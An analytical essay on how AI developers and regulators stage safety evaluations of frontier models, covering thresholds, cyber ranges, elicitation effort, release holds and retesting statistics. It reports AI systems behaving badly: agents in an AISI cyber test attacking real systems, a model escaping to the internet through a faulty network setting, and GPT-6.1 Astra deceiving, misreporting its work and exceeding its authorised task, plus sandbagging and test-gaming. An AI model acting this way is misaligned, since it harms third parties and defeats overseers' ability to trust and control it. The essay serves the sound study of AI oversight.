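OpenAI puts every model its framework covers through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that estimate whether the model has reached a threshold. Covered models include each new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, internal agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and existing models that it changes in an important way, such as by letting users fine-tune them. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold.

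The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. OpenAI says it emphasizes automated tests because it releases models more often, now that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training.

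If a model stays below the chosen scores, the group may clear it without a deep dive. A false pass in the automated tests can therefore end the assessment, as in any pipeline that clears a candidate at its first good result. OpenAI addresses this with periodic deep dives that check whether the automated tests work, but a few deep dives would establish little. If deep dives on 20 cleared models all confirmed the clearance, as many as 14% of cleared models could still be over a threshold, at 95% confidence, even assuming deep dives never make mistakes.

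Google uses light assessments mainly for updates. It runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as giving the model to a few trusted testers. After a later round of post-training (the stage that shapes a trained model's behaviour), it checks general benchmark scores and basic features such as the model's size, and may add shortened versions of the danger tests. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

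Google's rule compares each new version of a model with the last version that had a full assessment, not necessarily its immediate predecessor, so small improvements add up. Suppose a gain of 10 points on a benchmark would trigger a full assessment, and each update adds 3 points. Comparing each version with its immediate predecessor would never trigger one, but under Google's rule the fourth update would, because the total gain would be 12 points.

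Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of following a set sequence of light and full tests. Each report covers all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that the risks are significantly greater, so staff may already be using the model when the analysis appears.

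Anthropic still has to judge whether a new model is "significantly more capable", and that judgement serves as a light screening step. The policy doesn't specify tests for it. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The EU Code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as set amounts of training compute, and complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market.

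### Who decides, and on what grounds

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every 3–6 months, and significantly more capable models | Releases that could cross a threshold not covered by existing safeguards | First outside release; later versions with important gains | Chosen points in development; entry to the EU market |
| Light assessment first? | No set sequence | Yes | Yes, for updates | Yes |
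| Grounds for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Below the threshold, or safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Below the threshold, or remaining risk is acceptable | Risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the committee's advice | An internal governance body | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
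| After a dangerous result | Safeguards and disclosure; delay in some situations | Safeguards before release, or already during development at the higher level | More safeguards and security; no release until the risk is acceptable | More safeguards, restricted release or withdrawal |
| Testing effort | "Significant effort" | Enough to approximate what an attacker could achieve | Appropriate tools and compute | Adequate time, compute and staff |

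None of the three companies defines a pass as a maximum probability of harm, so two committees could reach different decisions from the same results without either breaking the rules. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the clearer structure but points out that the sections on safeguards don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

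Each company is both sponsor and tester, and makes the final decision itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

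Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. It gives the reviewers an almost complete report and asks them to comment within 30 days. They can publish their disagreements but can't block a release.

### A dangerous result usually leads to more testing

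OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must already have safeguards in place during development. It must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Neither result requires OpenAI to abandon the model. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, it prepared stronger safeguards for a release, by its own account. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced only that the company couldn't rule out a Critical level. This sequence resembles moving from a light assessment to a fuller one, except that the first result already led to precautions.

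Google also keeps models that cross its thresholds. If a model sets off an alert, Google examines how close it is to the dangerous level and plans a response, usually safeguards against misuse and protection against theft. Google then tests the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the most serious thresholds, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. In April 2026, Google added a lower set of "tracked" thresholds, which lead to a lighter version of the same process.

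Under these rules, the models that fail the first gate use the later part of the testing budget. Suppose the first gate costs 10 per model, the second costs 50, and 80% of models fail the first. If failure removes a model, the average cost is 10 + 0.2 × 50, or 20. If "failure" means crossing a capability threshold, and the second gate tests the safeguards for models that crossed it, the average is 10 + 0.8 × 50, or 50. A high failure rate therefore increases spending on later tests under the companies' rules, whereas it would reduce that spending in an elimination pipeline. A tester who expects more capable models should set aside more for testing safeguards.

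The first gate then saves money only on models that stay below the threshold. Once nearly every new model is likely to cross it, a developer can save time by assuming the next one will and testing the safeguards straight away. OpenAI's rules allow this because they cover only models that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address.

A false alarm also does less damage than in an elimination pipeline. The developer adds safeguards the model didn't need, which may inconvenience legitimate users, but it doesn't have to discard the model. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, which would reduce the extra work a false alarm causes. This strengthens the case for setting alerts well below the dangerous level.

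### Other differences from an elimination contest

The companies assess several dangers in parallel. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that crosses the threshold for cyberattacks still needs an assessment of biological risks, because the company may release it with safeguards against both.

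Suppose four assessments, each for a different hazard, cost 10 each and independently have a 20% chance of finding a problem. A pipeline that stops at the first problem would spend 29.5 on average, while one that always completes all four spends 40. When all four must be completed, ordering them by the ratio rule saves no money. The order affects only how soon the developer learns about each problem, which can still matter if some safeguards take months to build. The developer then has to decide how to divide trials among the hazards, and a light assessment can save money only on further tests for the same hazard.

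Thresholds are also absolute, at least on paper, so no team has to outspend another. But rivals can affect what a company requires once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google can take into account that a similar public model has weaker safeguards, on the grounds that Google's own release would then add little risk.

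A careless rival can make it easier for a model to pass a safety gate, which is almost the opposite of an elimination contest, where a stronger rival makes survival harder. Anthropic also has a rule that can make the gate harder to pass. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make a good case that they have contained catastrophic risks, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection for its own most capable models, and delay development and release until it does.

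Testing also continues after release. Anthropic's regular reports cover models that are already public, Google can revise its assessments in response to real incidents, and OpenAI reassesses models as people find better ways to draw out their abilities. A later test can correct a false pass if the company can still restrict access to the model. But once the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy, so only tests done before release can prevent harm.

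The most dangerous moment may also come before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, each with wider access: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to advance, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at every stage. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices in September 2026.

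Gates of this kind are placed according to when each risk arises rather than how much the tests cost. A cheap test for whether a model can break out of its training environment is useless if run after training. An expensive test may have to come first, even though the ratio rule would put it last. Similarly, Google's safeguards against misuse by outsiders have to be adequate only before external release, but its safeguards against models that could automate AI research must also be adequate before high-risk internal use.

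### How hard testers must try

*Elicitation* is the work of bringing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the effort put into elicitation may matter more than the number of test questions.

OpenAI tries to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. It tests with the most capable settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better techniques may appear later. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI must find a way around this or use a cautious upper estimate of its real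 ability.

Google also tries to anticipate the systems that people will build with a model, and says it seeks to use appropriate tools and compute. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into this area than it does. There, it may use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence. This reduces testing, but the model may already be accelerating research by the time the evidence appears.

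An early version of Anthropic's policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the figure because specific methods could become outdated, and replaced it with a general requirement to match the efforts that attackers would probably make. In the looser 2026 version, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks and makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for seeing that the policy gets sufficient resources.

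An elicitation budget set as a percentage is easy to audit and grows with the size of the model, but it has no direct connection to what an attacker can do. A small model that is good at biology may need more elicitation than a huge one that isn't. Matching attackers' effort is a better aim, but it is hard to verify because nobody knows exactly how hard they will try.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in the company's bug-bounty programme, who are rewarded for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. Comparing results with those of an independent group is more informative than counting hours or processors, although a state-sponsored attacker might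 still do better than both the system and the participants.

Under the EU Code, developers should give evaluation teams adequate time, computing power, staff and engineering support. The Code addresses resources more directly than the other three documents, but people could disagree about what counts as "adequate".

### Fixed schedules or discretion

With a fixed schedule, staff and outside testers know when they will be needed, and outsiders can see whether a company has kept its word. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for managers to skip a test when a release date is close. The auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' model had a similar reason to commit to checks in advance.

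Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late, but said the extra time had improved the tests. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

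Testing less often takes less staff time but requires earlier alerts. Suppose a thorough round takes a team six weeks. Testing every three months then takes almost half of the team's year, while testing every six months takes less than a quarter. Suppose also that a model's score on a danger test rises by 5 points a month, and the dangerous level is 80. A team that tests every three months can set the alert at 65, because a model just below 65 can't pass 80 before the next test. A team that tests every six months has to set it at 50 and will probably get more false alarms.

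If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the three-month tester must either lower the alert from 65 to 50 or keep it at 65 and test every six weeks. A fixed interval therefore stays safe only if progress does not speed up. Google says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress makes its margin too small. The EU Code's idea of testing at set amounts of training compute also addresses this, but it can miss gains from better tools or from additional training that uses little compute.

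Rules can also become outdated before anyone applies them. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level during the rewrite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the framework dated from 2023. A company limited to the tests it had listed in 2023 would have spent money on questions that no longer mattered and missed new risks.

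The sharper dispute is over what a developer must do after a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its earlier policies to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with public goals, regular reports and a duty to delay in particular situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

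In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly but argues that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Both arguments can be right about different parts of a policy. Anthropic's trouble with three-month deadlines is a good reason for flexibility about the timing and content of tests, but it has little bearing on whether a company should be free to proceed after a model fails them.

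Discretion is most open to abuse after the company has seen the results. When a model sets off one of Google's alerts, Google may change the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. That is reasonable if the original test was too easy, but an outsider would struggle to tell it apart from a company raising the threshold just to release a model. A company could make the difference easier to see by writing down, before the test, what evidence would justify a higher threshold.

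## What staged tests have cost and what happened to the models

The companies' written rules don't set testing budgets, so the main evidence of what testers spend is in technical reports and press coverage. The 2026 figures suggest that computing can be cheap even for a very hard test, and that most of the cost is paying the people who build the test and keep it safe to run.

### Twelve runs for $2,000 after five months of work

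AISI has published detailed figures for its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a well-protected company and was built without a deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the fastest cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

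Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that designing, building and securing the range took five months. Even if one person had done all the work for $10,000 a month (an invented figure), the range would have cost about 25 times as much as the runs. AISI also had help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

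The theory of sequential testing includes a cost for each trial and assumes that the test already exists. For a gate like Zero Energy, testers spend most of the money before the first trial. Stopping at GPT-6.2 Astra's first success would have saved only about $1,850. The other 11 runs were worth the money because 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below 78% with 95% confidence, while one success proves only that the model can break in.

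The token limit on each run can matter more than the number of runs. At the median run's price per token, a $50 run uses about 22 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million tokens would probably have turned 12 successes into failures.

AISI used such a limit for many runs on an earlier range, The Last Ones. For three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five of the 15 runs could go past ten million tokens, up to 100 million. For three newer ones, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, all ten runs could go to 100 million. If every run used its full allowance, the tokens after the first ten million in each run would make up 75% of the total under the first plan and 90% under the second. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of its ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all five long runs, but only a 3% chance of failing all ten.

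### How a last gate becomes an early one

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and no model had completed it before Mythos Preview did in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview then succeeded in six attempts out of ten and also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that had defeated every earlier model, as Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. (The rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement.)

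AISI built Zero Energy to stay ahead of this progress and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the range. A range that a model solves every time can't measure how much stronger the next model is, so AISI needs a new top gate after using the old one once.

Zero Energy may still be useful at a lower stage of the pipeline. The National Cyber Security Centre expects similar abilities to appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which lag the leading models by four to six months. Testers could check each of those for a few hundred dollars. But they have to pay for the next top gate before they know which model will need it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 leading systems studied in two years. At that rate, about six new ones would arrive while testers spent five months building the gate.

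When tests rise in difficulty, the best order depends on how capable the model is likely to be. If every model that can solve the hard range can also solve the easy one, testers can skip the easy range after a success on the hard one, or skip the hard range after a failure on the easy one. Suppose a run costs $50 on the easy range and $168 on the hard one. For a model that is certain to solve the easy range and has a 90% chance on the hard one, testing costs an average of $218 starting with the easy range and $173 starting with the hard one. For a weak model, with chances of 20% and 5%, the averages are $84 and $216. Testers who expect a strong model should therefore start with the hard range.

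Models don't always do worse on challenges labelled as harder. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside testing company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates of 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a tester who cleared GPT-5.6 Sol because of its poor score on the easy challenges would have missed that it did no worse on the hard ones.

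### Staff time and the danger of realistic tests

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At the same invented rate of $10,000 per person per month, those 24 person-months would cost as much as 1,400 median runs of Zero Energy.

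Apollo's team will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether strong tests can bring it out, whether it has already happened in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Most of these questions require training records and conversations with staff, so more runs of a standard test would not answer them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will make two further assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

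Evaluators' access still limits what they can achieve with this staff time. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the cuts affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

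Late tests can also be dangerous to run. During a cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while several teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and better test design. It reported the incident in August and could not resume most testing until around the start of October. Realism makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, but here it also made the test unsafe, and the repairs took staff time that a price per trial would not include.

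OpenAI similarly lost testing time after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to get limited access to the internet. The company then halted both training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised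 behaviour (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The size of the drops matters more than their number, which is hard to interpret alone because a model exactly as safe as its predecessor would score lower on about half of any set of noisy tests.

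This gate came after OpenAI had trained the model, when a rejection is most expensive. In the theory of sequential testing, the benefit of an early failure is the later tests it saves, but for a developer the training it saves may be worth far more. Suppose a quarter of training runs produce a model the developer can't release, and a check halfway through catches half of those. The check then saves an average of one sixteenth of the training budget (1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2). If training costs $100 million, the check is worth up to about $6 million, provided it rarely stops a good run.

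OpenAI has moved some of its holds to this earlier point. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the slowdown to the company's models breaking into the developer platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, were slowing its releases.

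Some holds still allow release to some users, an outcome that an elimination contest doesn't have. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A limited release reduces the harm from a false pass and leaves more time for slower tests.

### Anthropic's three delays

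Anthropic imposed a hold even earlier, before training began. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic therefore delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that it will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

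The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes both measures and adds that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Fourteen days is long enough for question sets and many red-teaming exercises, but not for most laboratory studies. In that time, a tester running one attempt at a time could complete 21 runs of median length with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, or seven with the slower GPT-6 Astra. The longer wait that Amodei proposes would allow some studies with people, if the testers had already recruited participants and prepared the protocol.

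Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the work is good enough. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wonders whether Anthropic just needed the time and computing power for other models. Another replies that the company is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up if the pause were only for show. A hold with no published pass mark is hard to model as a test, because outsiders can't estimate how often it stops the wrong run or releases one too soon.

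### Pressure from release dates

Outside testers described shrinking test periods to Axios. California's attorney general made a broader accusation in a November 2026 lawsuit, which alleged that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Two months earlier, Jain had described the company's safety bar as extremely high.

OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the day before its annual developer conference, which is evidence that a release date doesn't always take priority. The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. By Amodei's account, the company held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost a large part of its lead. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, observes that the major companies already test before release, but that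 this doesn't guarantee their tests have any force.

A fixed release date puts the most time pressure on the last test, because every earlier delay leaves less time for it. One precaution is to start the slowest test first and run the cheap ones alongside it. This wastes money running the slow test on candidates that fail a cheap one, but it helps keep the slow test from being cut short.

### Repair and retest

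A developer whose model fails can repair it and submit it again. GPT-6.2 Astra was in public use by December, about two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers can keep resubmitting, some unsafe models will eventually pass by luck.

Suppose a gate wrongly passes an unsafe candidate 10% of the time, and the sponsor keeps resubmitting the candidate after repairs that don't work. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. By the seventh attempt, the chance rises to 52%.

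A pass on the second attempt is also weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first. Suppose one candidate in five is unsafe and the gate wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. Then 2.6% of the candidates that pass the first time are unsafe, compared with 82% of those that fail. If the sponsor's repairs do nothing, 32% of the failed candidates that pass a second test will be unsafe. If repairs fix half of the unsafe ones, that falls to about 7%. Repairs would have to fix roughly three quarters of them for a second-attempt pass to be as strong evidence of safety as a first-attempt pass. A tester therefore needs evidence about the repair itself, such as an explanation of what caused the failure and why it should not recur.

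Testers can reduce lucky passes by requiring more clean trials per attempt. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 10% over five attempts, they have to lower the chance on each attempt to about 2.1%. For a hazard that appears in 1% of trials, this means requiring 386 clean trials per attempt instead of 230.

The number of attempts is seldom known in advance, so the tester can allow a 5% chance of a false pass at the first attempt and halve it at each later one. The total then stays below 10% however many attempts the sponsor makes. The first attempt requires 299 trials without a failure, and each later one requires about 69 more than the one before. Longer tests also produce more false rejections. If a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable, a candidate with that rate has a 79% chance of completing 230 trials without a failure but only a 68% chance of completing 386.

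A stricter bar doesn't catch a candidate that has been trained on the test. Suppose a candidate gives a dangerous answer to 1% of all possible prompts. A gate with 300 prompts finds about three of these, and the sponsor trains the candidate to answer only those three safely. It will now pass the same 300 prompts, although it still fails on about 1% of the others. A fresh random set of 300 would catch it 95% of the time. Fresh tests make the attempts independent again, but without a stricter bar, five independent attempts give a 41% chance of a false pass, so the tester needs both.

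According to *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models and check that repairs worked. These tests cover only known problems, and models can learn to recognise their patterns, so OpenAI also uses changing tests, in which AI agents search for new failures. The results depend on the agents' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a failure occurs in real use. A tester can't use them to work out the false-pass rate that the calculations above require.

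Drawing 300 new prompts from a large pool takes almost no work, while building a new range like Zero Energy can take months. It makes sense to send a repaired candidate through fresh versions of the easily replaced tests first, and to keep at least one test that is hard to replace unused until the candidate passes them. The candidate has to repeat the early gates anyway, because a repair can undo an earlier pass. This happened in Zheng and colleagues' case, where safety training lowered the model's score for following instructions.

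### The models' assumptions and the record

Developers can get more testing time by delaying a release, while an outside tester usually has only the time the developer allows. A developer is therefore closer to Ghosh and Stong's backers who pay in instalments than to a player with a fixed budget.

Rivals matter less directly than in an elimination contest, but a model can be valuable long before release. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Internal use can therefore be like a large runner-up's prize, giving a model value even if it isn't released. Anthropic's 14-day wait slightly reduces that value.

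In the table, "later" means towards the gates nearest release. The last row covers an unstated assumption in most of the models.

| Assumption | Record | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is fixed | Developers added weeks or months; outside testers often had a fixed period | Later for developers, who can add time after a worrying result; outside testers should start slow tests early |
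| Rivals compete for places | Models face a bar, not a quota; competition acts through release dates and internal use | Sponsors have less reason to spend everything early, but internal use still favours early gates |
| A candidate that fails is out | Developers delay, repair or restrict models | Some early, for warnings that leave time to repair; more late, for stricter retests |
| Tests are independent | Models can recognise tests, and sponsors can train on questions they failed | Away from repeating one test and towards different ones, often later because realistic tests tend to come last |
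| Failure rates are known | A range that AISI expected to last through 2026 fell at its first use | Earlier, on a few trials at every gate, including the hardest, before settling the split |
| The test exists, and only trials cost money | Zero Energy took five months to build and $168 for a median run | Towards the late gates, but long before the candidate arrives |
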